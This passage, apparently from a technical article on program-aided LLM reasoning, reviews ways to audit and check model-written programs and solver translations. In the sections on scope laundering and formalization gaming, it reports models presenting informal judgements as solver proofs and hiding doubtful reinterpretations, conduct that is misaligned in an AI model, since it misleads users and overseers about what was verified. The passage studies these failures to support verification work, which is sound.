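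Harder problems may well lead models to guess and search, as Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest, but the prompts for the two sets also differed. The labels are uncertain too. They come from a small classifier that uses features such as the number of function calls and unused variables. Its labels matched human ones on 81 per cent of a held-out sample, but that sample came only from ASDiv. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from the shares how often current models do this.

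The researchers read some of the no-logic programs for MATH500 and found that StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned the answer immediately, while GPT-4o-mini often worked through the problem in comments and then returned a number. Those comments are a chain of thought written in prose inside a Python file, and nothing in the program forces the answer to follow from them.

Programs that only stated a result were sometimes more accurate than programs that worked it out. On MATH500, 46.1 per cent of StarCoder2's no-logic programs gave the right answer, against 10 per cent of its conceptual ones. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had memorised answers, but it may instead have skipped the steps mainly on problems that were easy for it. Either way, a developer who looks only at accuracy could end up favouring programs that contain no reasoning to audit.

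A model can also hide only part of the work. The annotation guidelines include a problem in which one number is twice another, their sum is 12, and the task is to find their greatest common divisor:

```python
x = 4
y = 8
answer = math.gcd(x, y)
```

The interpreter computes the divisor, but the language model has already solved for the two numbers, 4 and 8. Neither appears in the problem, so a reader has to solve that part again to check them. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 programs that Llama and StarCoder2 had written and the classifier had labelled primitive, and found that 8 contained a mistake in a similar hidden step, which the model had worked out without showing it.

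By contrast, a wrong concept is easy to see if the program names it. In a sample of 20 conceptual programs by the same two models, 18 called the wrong concept. A reader who sees `math.gcd` in a program meant to find the smallest common multiple can identify the mistake at once, but from `return 6` would know only that the answer was wrong.

### Auditing the house program

Al-Khalili and colleagues found that people agreed poorly when they assigned one label to a whole program, but much better when they labelled each line. When two people independently annotated 50 programs, their line labels matched 93 per cent of the time, and the program labels derived from them always matched. These labels describe what a line does, not whether it is right, but it makes sense to check a translation line by line too.

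For an audit, each line should do one thing. The faulty house program then reads:

```python
purchase_price = 80000
repair_cost = 50000
rise = 1.5
value_before_rise = purchase_price + repair_cost
new_value = value_before_rise * (1 + rise)
profit = new_value - purchase_price - repair_cost
```

The auditor looks for the phrase that supports each value and operation:

| Line | Phrase in the problem | Result |
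|---|---|---|
| `purchase_price` | "buys a house for 80,000" | Matches |
| `repair_cost` | "spends 50,000 on repairs" | Matches |
| `rise` | "150 per cent" | Matches, since 150 / 100 is 1.5 |
| `value_before_rise` | None for the addition | Unsupported |
| `new_value` | "raise the value of the house by" | Matches, since "by" means adding the rise to the old value |
| `profit` | "What profit would a sale at the new value bring?" | Matches: sale price minus both costs |

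Only the fourth line lacks support. It should be `value_before_rise = purchase_price`. In the shorter version of the program, the addition was part of a longer expression. Here it has its own line, and the variable name prompts the reader to ask what the value was before the rise.

The corrected line doesn't exactly match any phrase in the problem either, because the problem gives the price of the house and not its value. Treating the two as equal is reasonable, but the auditor should record it as an assumption. A line with no matching phrase may still be correct, but someone has to judge whether it is.

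The auditor also has to work from the phrases to the lines, because a missing step has no line to check. If the model had used the right base but ended with `profit = new_value - purchase_price`, the program would return 120,000. Every value and operation in it would have some support in the text, but it would never subtract the 50,000 for repairs. Software that checks for unused variables could flag `repair_cost`, but Python would run the program without an error.

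An audit becomes harder as the model does more of the work itself. The faulty program is equivalent to this line:

```python
profit = 130000 * 1.5    # 195,000
```

No phrase in the problem contains 130,000, so the auditor has to guess where it came from. If the model writes only `profit = 195000`, the auditor has to solve the problem from scratch. A developer can make programs easier to audit by telling the model to copy each number from the text into a named variable and leave all arithmetic to the interpreter. The developer can also reject programs that contain unexplained numbers, although some, such as the 7 days in a week, are legitimate.

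Even a complete audit doesn't show how the model chose its formulation, so the model's prose may be worth keeping despite its weaknesses. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on formalization gaming, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mentioned in its reasoning a doubtful reinterpretation that the finished code did not reveal. Such a comment is a useful warning, but the formulation can be wrong even when the reasoning contains no such comment.

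### Do people find errors faster in code?

An auditable record helps only if people can find the errors in it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of code against prose in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, drawn from the set that Li and colleagues had built. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step.

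One group saw an ordinary prose chain. The other three saw interactive displays with coloured variables, a summary of the problem, and buttons for moving through the steps. These displays presented the solution as prose, as pseudo-code (code-like lines written for people to read), or as a diagram:

| Format | Right verdict | Faulty step identified | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
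| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students did better with interactive pseudo-code than with plain prose, but they did almost as well with interactive prose. The difference in verdicts between the two interactive formats was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in time between any two formats. Most of the improvement seems to come from the interactive display rather than the code. The share of correct verdicts is a weak measure, because a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 per cent. Identifying the faulty step is a better test. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is probably a copying error, so their statistics need some caution.

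Structure alone may not help people find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. None of the formats was code, but some divided the solution into a plan and its execution or into smaller questions. Participants located 95.5 per cent of planted errors in simple prose chains and raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of correct chains. When the solution began with a plan, they located 57.1 per cent of errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of correct solutions, yet most participants preferred this format.

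Plain prose was the worst format in one study and the best in the other, so the details of the display and the task evidently matter a great deal. It is plausible that people find translation errors faster in programs, but no study seems to have tested this by showing people the same solution as a runnable program and as prose in otherwise identical displays. Neither experiment included professional programmers, who might do better with code than students do.

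### When the reported answer doesn't come from the program

So far we have assumed that the system reports what the program returned. If the language model writes the final answer, it can instead take the answer from its prose reasoning, as several models did in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*. A model can also attribute an answer to a solver that did not return it.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using sentences from real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a contract clause guarantees a claim (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Five language models translated the clauses and claims into logic. The researchers ran each model's translations through the solver Z3, and separately prompted the same model to classify each clause-claim pair by running the solver on the formulas.

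All five models sometimes reported an entailment or a contradiction where Z3 returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because an informal judgement appears to be the result of a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 per cent if we leave out invalid inputs for Qwen. The fault is more serious if the models could run Z3 in the experiment, because a model without access to the solver could only have reasoned informally or refused.

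An example in the paper shows how such a gap can arise. A clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim to be checked is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The correct label is neutral, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might reasonably assume that it does. If a model makes the same assumption and presents its answer as Z3's, the reader can't tell that the answer depends on that assumption.

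In the main results, every model's informal answers matched the human labels more often than Z3's answers did, with 69.1 against 48.3 per cent for Qwen. Part of that gap comes from code that never ran properly, which counted against Z3. The paper's figures also conflict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 83.0 per cent for the model and 74.5 per cent for Z3, but a separate breakdown of errors adds up to 19.8 per cent for the model and 12.0 per cent for Z3. Whichever was more accurate, a reader who believes that a solver proved the claim when it did not has been misled, even if the claim is true.

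Huang and Deng examined a simpler case, in which the solver had run and the language model only had to report its result. They call this last step narration. Five small open models received verdicts on whether short logical formulas had a solution. With no misleading text in the prompt, they reported the wrong conclusion in 4 of 240 cases, all from Llama-3.1-8B. Text that contradicted the verdict made wrong reports far more common, and models sometimes quoted the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. These were yes-or-no results, so the low error rate may not hold for a long delivery plan that a model has to summarise.

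Huang and Deng recommend removing the language model from this step. Ordinary code can convert the solver's verdict into the answer and show it to the user. For the house problem, the system would display the value of `profit`, and the model could add an explanation beside it. If the model has to write the answer, the developer can compare its conclusion with the program's output and reject any mismatch. This requires the system to keep its own log of the program, its inputs and its output, because a model's statement that it ran the program is not evidence that it did.

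## Checking a program when the answer is unknown

A system in use has no reference answer, so a developer must decide whether to trust an output using only the problem text, the program and what it prints. Checks range from a few extra lines of code to several more calls to a language model.

### Carrying units through the calculation

A library such as Pint can attach units to Python numbers. For the 12-litre tank that fills at 250 millilitres a minute, the program becomes:

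```python
time = (12 * u.litre) / (250 * u.millilitre / u.minute)
print(time.to(u.minute))    # 48.0 minute
```

The library converts between litres and millilitres, so the answer is no longer wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the model had multiplied instead of dividing, the result would not be a time, and the program would stop at the last line with an error message.

Counts take more work, because most unit software treats them as plain numbers. *ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) describes a GSM8K problem in which Pete buys two boxes of 90 contact lenses. Each box costs $100 less 10 per cent, and the task is to find the cost of each pair of lenses. The answer is $2, but 13 of the 16 programs that a model wrote returned $1, the cost of a single lens. A developer could catch this error by defining a pair as two lenses and requiring an answer in dollars per pair. The software would then convert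 $1 per lens into $2 per pair.

The check fails when the model attaches the wrong unit to a number. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, 15 programs treated $4 as the cost of a pack of canvas bags when it was the cost of one bag. A program that labels the price "dollars per pack" can still have consistent units throughout. The check also can't detect the wrong sign in the bakery program, because that program subtracts loaves from loaves.

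### Asserting a plausible range

In Python, an `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false. These two would have caught errors from earlier sections:

```python
assert pieces == int(pieces)    # a gallery owns whole pieces of art
assert profit > 31.1            # removing a discount raises the profit
```

The faulty gallery program returned 1000.5, and the faulty shopkeeper program returned about 29.5. Conditions that follow from the particular problem, like the one on the shopkeeper's profit, are more useful than general limits. General limits catch only obvious mistakes, so they would miss the faulty house program's profit of 195,000.

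A model that has misread the problem may write an assertion that fits its misreading. A developer who handles the same kind of question every day can instead write the conditions once by hand, such as a limit on the length of a driver's shift.

Lu and colleagues also use a filter that needs no knowledge of the problem. It rejects any program that simply returns a number or that contains fewer than two of the numbers in the text. If the text has only one number, the program must contain it. This filter would reject `return 70000` for the house problem, but it would not catch a program that uses every number in the text and combines them wrongly.

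### Changing one input

A developer can change a number in the program, run it again, and check whether the output changes as the problem implies. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. If the grocery store returned 7 loaves to the bakery instead of 6, the bakery should have one more loaf left. The correct program's output rises from 74 to 75, but the output of the program with the wrong sign falls from 62 to 61.

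The same test exposes the faulty house program. Suppose the repairs cost 51,000 instead of 50,000 and still raise the house's value by 150 per cent. The profit should fall by 1,000. The corrected program's profit falls from 70,000 to 69,000, but the faulty program's rises from 195,000 to 196,500. If changing a quantity doesn't change the output, the program may have left it out, as when the model forgets to subtract the repairs.

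Changing an input and checking which way the answer moves won't catch an error that leaves the direction of change intact. Doubling the flow into the tank halves the filling time whether or not the units match, and lengthening the fence by 3 metres adds one post whether or not the program counts the post at the end. When the program uses a solver, the problem text often determines only the direction in which the optimum can move. If the workshop had to make three chairs per table instead of two, its best profit could not rise. The correct program's profit falls from 1,080 to 1,050 and the profit from the program with the ratio reversed stays at 1,200, so both programs pass.

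### Putting the answer back into the text

Substitution tests the answer against each sentence of the problem. The workshop program with the ratio reversed returned 24 tables and no chairs:

```python
tables, chairs = 24, 0
print(4 * tables + 2 * chairs <= 96)    # enough wood?   True
print(chairs >= 2 * tables)             # enough chairs? False
```

The second test fails, which exposes the error. The person or model doing the check has to write these lines from the problem text. Copying the program's constraints would prove nothing, because the solver's answer already satisfies them.

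For a calculation, substitution often means working backwards. If the bakery has 62 loaves left, adding the 132 sold and subtracting the 6 returned gives 188, not the 200 it baked. The same calculation with 74 gives 200. But someone who again assumes that the returned loaves left the bakery will calculate 62 + 132 + 6 = 200 and accept the wrong answer.

Substitution can't reveal that an over-constrained program missed a better solution, because it checks only the plan the program returned. If chairs earn 30 each, the plan from the version that requires exactly two chairs per table still passes, although 48 chairs and no tables would earn more.

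A developer can look for this fault by putting a plan known to be legal into the program. If we fix the workshop program's variables at 0 tables and 48 chairs, the version with the equals sign reports no solution, so it rules out a legal plan. A firm could use last week's actual delivery routes in the same way, provided the rules have not changed.

The table applies the four checks to errors from earlier sections. In it, the range check uses wide limits, such as 0 to 200 loaves, and substitution uses a correct reading of the text.

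| Error | Units | Range | Changed input | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank: litres divided by millilitres | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Bakery: returned loaves subtracted | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| House: percentage of the wrong amount | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Fence: gaps counted instead of posts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Workshop: ratio reversed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
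| Workshop: "at least" lost, chairs earn 30 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Worked examples like these show what each check can catch, but not how many errors it would catch in practice.

### Agreement among several programs

A language model can write a different program each time it receives the same problem, so a developer can sample ten or more programs, run them all, and take the most common output. This method is called self-consistency, and the share of programs that produce that output serves as a measure of confidence.

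Voting removes mistakes that differ from one program to the next. Suppose each program has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and the other 60 per cent is spread evenly over 12 wrong answers. On average, six of 15 programs will give the right answer and fewer than one will give any particular wrong answer. The vote will usually be right even though most of the programs are wrong.

Voting lowers accuracy when most of the programs share a misreading. If a sentence has only two possible readings and the model chooses the right one 40 per cent of the time, a single program is right 40 per cent of the time, but the majority of 15 programs is right only 21 per cent of the time. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to settle on the reading the model chooses most often, whether or not it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this backfire and examines it in small models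 on hard science questions. According to a review in Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the problems for one model and 65.7 per cent for another.

Lu and colleagues give examples from program-aided reasoning. Their system combines two votes on each problem, one among 16 prose solutions and one among 16 programs. The winner of the prose vote stands unless another answer has a higher score. In the main tests, the score was

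(prose votes + 1) × (program votes + 1)⁴

so programs counted for much more than prose. On six of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the prose vote was right and the system replaced it with a wrong answer. All six replacements came from misreadings. In two of them, all 16 programs agreed on the wrong answer: they subtracted one day's driving instead of four, or left out a detour. Lu and colleagues looked only at harmful replacements, so these cases don't show how often unanimous programs are wrong.

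Better instructions helped more than extra samples. With an ordinary prompt, the majority answer from 16 programs was right on 1,090 problems, and the majority answer from 64 was right on 1,131. When the prompt told the model to identify the exact quantity requested before writing code, the majority answer from 16 programs was right on 1,143. Adding the prose vote raised this to 1,146 when a tiny model wrote the prose and to 1,169 when a larger one did. All the models were small Qwen2.5 models, so stronger models may gain less.

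Using different models may make shared misreadings less likely, but it doesn't prevent them. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both mistook the travelling purchaser problem for the travelling salesman problem. Running the programs on changed data can also reveal errors that the original data hides. The correct workshop program and the one with the equals sign agree when a chair earns 20 but not when it earns 30, so at least one must be wrong.

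### How far agreement can serve as confidence

When nine out of ten programs agree, their answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right only if agreement is a well-calibrated measure of confidence. A measure is well calibrated if its confidence levels match, on average, how often the answers are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

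*Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared programs with prose chains by this measure, using ten samples per problem from four models on five sets of reasoning problems. Programs were better calibrated in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo but only five of the ten with two LLaMA 2 models. The largest difference was for gpt-3.5-turbo on counting objects, where calibration error was 0.38 with prose chains and 0.03 with programs. Higher accuracy alone did not explain the advantage for the OpenAI models, but no clear advantage remained for the LLaMA models after allowing for accuracy.

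These models are now outdated, and recent tests of agreement mostly concern prose. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that agreement is not a probability of being correct. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement among ten samples had a calibration error of 0.075 to 0.092 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, for four models, including versions of Gemini and Claude. It also notes that voting on the text of programs doesn't work, because two programs that do the same thing rarely match word for word. In program-aided reasoning, the vote should therefore be on the programs' outputs.

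Agreement between a model's answers may be harder to interpret when the model reasons at length. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38 to 51 per cent.

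Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct by a factor of 2.7 on average, so voting was not much worse overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree. This has not been tested for programs. For now, disagreement among samples is a better reason to examine a program than agreement is to trust it.

### Round-trip checking

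A round trip compares two formal versions of the same text, and it has four steps. Take the rule "Every fragile parcel goes by van":

1. A language model translates the rule into logic: fragile → van.
2. A separate call, which sees only the formula, translates it back into prose: "If a parcel is fragile, it goes by van."
3. Another call, which sees only the new sentence, translates that into logic.
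4. A solver looks for a case in which one formula is true and the other false.

If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. If step 3 produced van → fragile, the solver could return a case with a sturdy parcel in the van, which the original formula allows and the new one forbids.

The test can miss errors made in step 1. Suppose the model reverses the rule and writes van → fragile. An accurate back-translation is "Every parcel that goes by van is fragile", and an accurate translation of that sentence is van → fragile again. The two formulas match, so the rule passes although its meaning has changed. The same happens if the model drops a condition in step 1. The solver isn't given the original sentence, so someone still has to compare that sentence with the back-translation.

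*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated the rules into formulas using a fixed vocabulary for each area of law, and the solver Z3 compared the formulas. Between 45 and 67 per cent of rules passed on the first attempt, depending on the model and the area.

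To check whether the round-trip test detected changes in meaning, they used a smaller language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if this model labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After repairs, rules that still failed the round trip had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. For GPT-5.2 on traffic law, 34.6 per cent of failing rules had drifted, compared with 13.7 per cent of passing ones.

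That difference is real, but it makes a weak detector. Before any repairs, 86 translations had drifted, but only 47 of them failed the round trip. Another 148 failed without having drifted. The measure of drift is unreliable, since a poor back-translation can make a good formula look bad. One of the researchers judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the verdicts and found minor errors in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed, but no serious errors in either group.

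The blind spot makes it surprising that the test predicts drift at all. The test may predict drift because some rules are hard to translate in any direction. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the rules no method could repair often contained nested conditions, exceptions, or concepts missing from the vocabulary.

### Repairing a single stage

When a rule fails, the fault may lie in the first translation, the back-translation or the second translation into logic. Amrollahi and colleagues had a language model read the original and all three translations, name the earliest faulty stage, and explain the fault. The system then rewrote only that stage, reran the later ones, and repeated the test, for up to three rounds. They compared this with repairing a stage at random and with starting again from the original text. The figures are the shares of rules that passed in the end:

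| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random stage | Start again | Diagnosed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis worked well for Claude, although its small lead on the wildlife rules disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first translation in 83 per cent of its traffic diagnoses and 97 per cent of its wildlife diagnoses. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7 per cent for traffic and 94.7 per cent for wildlife.

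The pass rate can rise without the formulas improving. Repairing the back-translation or the second formula helps a rule pass but doesn't change the first formula, which is the one a system would use. About three quarters of Claude's diagnoses on traffic rules pointed to those later stages. In the published counts, summed over both models and both areas of law, repair with each model's own diagnoses raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80. Most of the repairs seem to have made the test pass without bringing the formula closer to the law.

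### Specialised reviewers

A language model can also review the program against the text. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimisation problems, examining the problem description, a mathematical model of the problem, and the solver code together. The mathematical model may misstate the description, or the code may differ from the mathematical model.

The reviewers look for 83 types of error in four families:

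| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | A sign error turns a cost into a gain |
| Variables | 18 | The program allows fractions of an item that comes only in whole units |
| Constraints | 31 | "Exactly two" becomes "at most two" |
| Implementation | 16 | The code leaves out a constraint that the mathematical model contains |

A coordinating model chooses which of four specialists, one for each family, should examine a case. Each specialist identifies the suspect element and the type of error, and gives evidence. The coordinator can get a second opinion from another specialist. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and rank the findings. The system may also report no findings.

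This kind of review can find errors that comparison with a known optimum would miss. For example, a program that omits the workshop's limit of 30 chairs can still find the best plan, because that plan has only 24 chairs. Li and colleagues found that, for some models, up to 31.1 per cent of the programs that matched the reference optimum still contained an error.

The tests of OptArgus used three collections of optimisation models. The first has 484 correct models, to measure how often the system raises false alarms. The second has 1,266 models with one planted error each. The third has 6,292 models that 13 language models wrote for the same 484 problems and that optimisation specialists labelled by hand. For comparison, a single language-model reviewer received the same material and list of errors in one prompt. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2.

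| Measure | Single reviewer | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models: no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors: top finding names the right family | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors: top finding names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Real outputs: F1 score for detecting any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |

OptArgus's main gain over the single reviewer was fewer false alarms. It reported an error in 14.7 per cent of the correct models, while the single reviewer did so in more than half. If one program in five were faulty, and an error counted as detected when the top finding named the right family of error, about 57 per cent of OptArgus's alarms would be genuine, compared with 26 per cent of the single reviewer's. About 6 per cent of the programs that OptArgus passed would still be faulty.

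Those estimates are probably optimistic, because they rely on planted errors. Models written by language models can contain several errors at once, or errors that are harder to describe. The F1 score for these real outputs combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of faulty models that the system flags. A score of 0.617 could mean that both shares were about 62 per cent. Detection was weakest for implementation errors (F1 score of 0.431) and errors in variables (0.495). Errors in variables were also the most common, affecting 1,126 of the models, about twice as many as errors in constraints.

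The advantage over a single reviewer remained when both systems used Qwen3-Max-Preview instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, though the lead in naming the exact type of planted error became small. Having all four specialists examine every case improved some scores slightly, but letting the coordinator choose among them cut specialist calls by more than half. Because the planted errors came from the same list that the reviewers used, the tests provide little evidence about errors missing from that list. The reviewers are also language models reading the same text as the model that wrote the program, so they may misread it in the same way.

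## Correcting a program that runs but is wrong

Retrying after a crash often works because the error message describes the fault. The faulty house program prints 195,000 and exits without an error message, so nothing triggers a retry and the system reports the wrong profit.

A solver doesn't help correct such a program either. If a problem has nine conditions and the model writes only seven, CP-SAT solves the seven-condition version and reports an optimum. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* points out that its refinement rounds then have no failure to report to the model. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that retries when the program crashes, the solver reports that no solution exists, or the goal has no finite optimum. On three collections of optimisation problems, most of the system's failures were wrong optimal values, which never triggered a retry.

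Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, varied the number of retries. GPT-4o translated 230 questions from a law school admission test into programs for the solver Z3, with one program per question:

| Retries allowed | Programs that ran | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

The third retry can't have caused the drop, because it affected only the six programs that still failed after two retries, and those already counted as wrong. The model wrote new programs in each run, and differences between them must explain the 21 lost correct answers. The safer conclusion is that one retry was enough to make nearly all the programs run, but more than half of those still did not give the right answer.

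### How much self-reflection corrects

In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solver programs for IndustryOR, a collection of industrial planning problems. The model then went through three rounds of self-reflection, each time reviewing its earlier attempt and any feedback before writing a new version. This corrected 66.7 per cent of the errors that made a program crash or left the solver with no solution, but only 21.4 per cent of the errors in programs that returned a value. Errors of the second kind were more common.

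The paper's scores imply that its version of IndustryOR had only 42 problems, so one more correction would shift either percentage by several points. The first group also mixes crashes with reports that no solution exists, and those reports aren't always errors.

### A scoring model for programs that run

Zhou and colleagues' system, SemOPT, adds the missing signal with a scoring model. This is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, modified to read a problem and a program and return a number instead of text. A higher number means the program seems more faithful to the problem.

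To train the scoring model, the researchers took 3,000 problems with known optimal values and had a language model write several programs for each. They discarded programs that crashed or had no solution, then sorted the rest into a "right" group that returned the known value and a "wrong" group that didn't. The scoring model therefore could not succeed by recognising code that crashes.

The wrong programs written by the model contained mostly common mistakes. To cover rarer ones, the researchers also altered right programs in ten ways:

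| Part of the program | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Variables | Allow fractions where the problem needs whole numbers; remove a limit |
| Objective | Swap minimising and maximising; reverse the sign of a coefficient; drop a term |
| Constraints | Reverse an inequality; change the number on its right-hand side; swap two variables; loop over the wrong set; delete the constraint |

For instance, swapping the variables in the workshop's ratio turns `chairs >= 2 * tables` into `tables >= 2 * chairs`. Altered programs that still returned a value went into the group of wrong programs.

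Both groups probably contain some mislabelled programs. A program can return the right value despite a wrong constraint, like the version of the workshop program with the equals sign. An alteration can also be harmless. Removing the workshop's upper limit of 24 tables changes nothing, because the wood runs out at that point, but the altered program would still be labelled wrong.

Training used pairs of one right and one wrong program for the same problem. If the scoring model gives them the scores *r* and *w*, the penalty is

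−log σ(*r* − *w*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

If the right program scores 2 and the wrong one 1, the penalty is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is about 1.31. Training reduces the average penalty, which raises the scores of right programs relative to wrong ones. One right program can form a pair with each of several wrong ones, which gives more training examples than labelling each program once.

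The result is useful but far from reliable. On ComplexLP, a set of harder problems, a randomly chosen correct program outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 82 per cent of the time. The figure was 70 per cent with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge and 62 per cent with Qwen3-4B before training. In one test, the researchers changed a problem to allow fractional amounts of food but left the program's whole-number requirement unchanged. The program's score fell from 0.72 to 0.41, which suggests that the score reflects how well the program matches the text, not only how tidy the code is.

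### Searching from strategy to code

SemOPT accepts the first program if its score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. Otherwise it searches for a better one in three stages. A strategy chooses the decision variables and the type of problem, such as whether quantities can be fractions. A mathematical model states the objective and constraints, and solver code implements them. The search, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, repeats these steps:

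1. Choose a promising strategy or partly finished model, and have the language model propose four ways to continue.
2. Complete one of them as solver code and run it, with up to three retries after an error.
3. Score the code, giving 0 to any program that still fails.
4. Add the score to the record of the model and strategy that led to the code.

Later rounds favour choices with high average scores but also try some rarely visited ones. If a strategy is wrong, the programs built on it should score badly, and the search can move to another strategy instead of repeatedly rewriting equations.

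In one IndustryOR problem, a factory may meet demand late, but the first program did not allow stock to fall below zero. Correcting it required adding a variable for overdue orders and changing a constraint. Both versions ran, and the scoring model gave the correct one 0.56 and the other 0.44. Even the correct version would have been below the 0.6 that SemOPT requires to accept a first attempt.

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, wrote the programs. On the three harder datasets the results were:

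| Method | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Self-reflection | 54.8% | 39.6% | 38.9% |
| Best competing method | 59.5% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| SemOPT, program with the highest score | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |
| SemOPT, any sampled program right | 66.7% | 86.5% | 72.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6 points over the strongest competitor on these datasets. That figure matches the last row, which counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled programs is right. Someone without a reference answer has to use the program with the highest score, which reduces the average gain to 3.7 points. The datasets are also small. SemOPT's lead on IndustryOR comes from two problems, and ComplexOR has only 18 problems.

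The improvement over a single attempt is much larger, and on ComplexLP most of it seems to come from the search. Accuracy was 50.5 per cent when the scoring model only chose among complete programs. The three-stage search reached 78.4 per cent with an ordinary language model as judge and 82.9 per cent with the trained scoring model.

Using a larger model to write the programs made little difference. With Qwen3-Max, SemOPT scored 82.0 per cent on ComplexLP and 66.7 per cent on ComplexOR. The tests didn't include any of the strongest models available in late 2026, so the results don't show how much the method would help stronger models. Of the 40 problems that SemOPT still got wrong with GPT-4.1 Nano, 28 had errors in the mathematical model, most often in a constraint. Nine had the wrong strategy, and three had errors introduced in the code.

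### Discarding impossible and ambiguous readings

Draft-and-Prune relies on the fact that a multiple-choice question has exactly one right option, and doesn't need a trained scoring model. The language model first drafts up to 20 plans in ordinary language, each listing the objects in the problem and explaining how each sentence will become a condition. It drafts them with some randomness so that the plans can reflect different readings of the text. It then writes a program from each plan without randomness, to keep the code stable, and gets up to two retries if the program crashes.

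Each program tests every option. Suppose a question asks which of five people could sit in the first chair, and only one could. A program that omits a seating rule might accept four people, and a program with a reversed rule might accept none. The system discards both programs because neither leaves exactly one option, then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining programs.

With GPT-4 and 20 programs per question, discarding programs made a large difference on one of four tests:

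| Test | All programs vote | After discarding | Best competing translation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 45.1% | 78.4% | 53.3% |
| ProofWriter (claims tested against rules) | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| PrOntoQA (artificial chains of deduction) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 99.3% | 99.5% | 94.3% |

The other three tests left almost no room for improvement. On AR-LSAT, discarding made the answers more reliable, while extra programs mainly let the system answer more questions. With one program per question, GPT-4o answered 44.6 per cent of the questions after discarding, and 89.4 per cent of those answers were correct. With 20 programs, it answered 89.6 per cent of the questions, and 87.1 per cent of those answers were correct.

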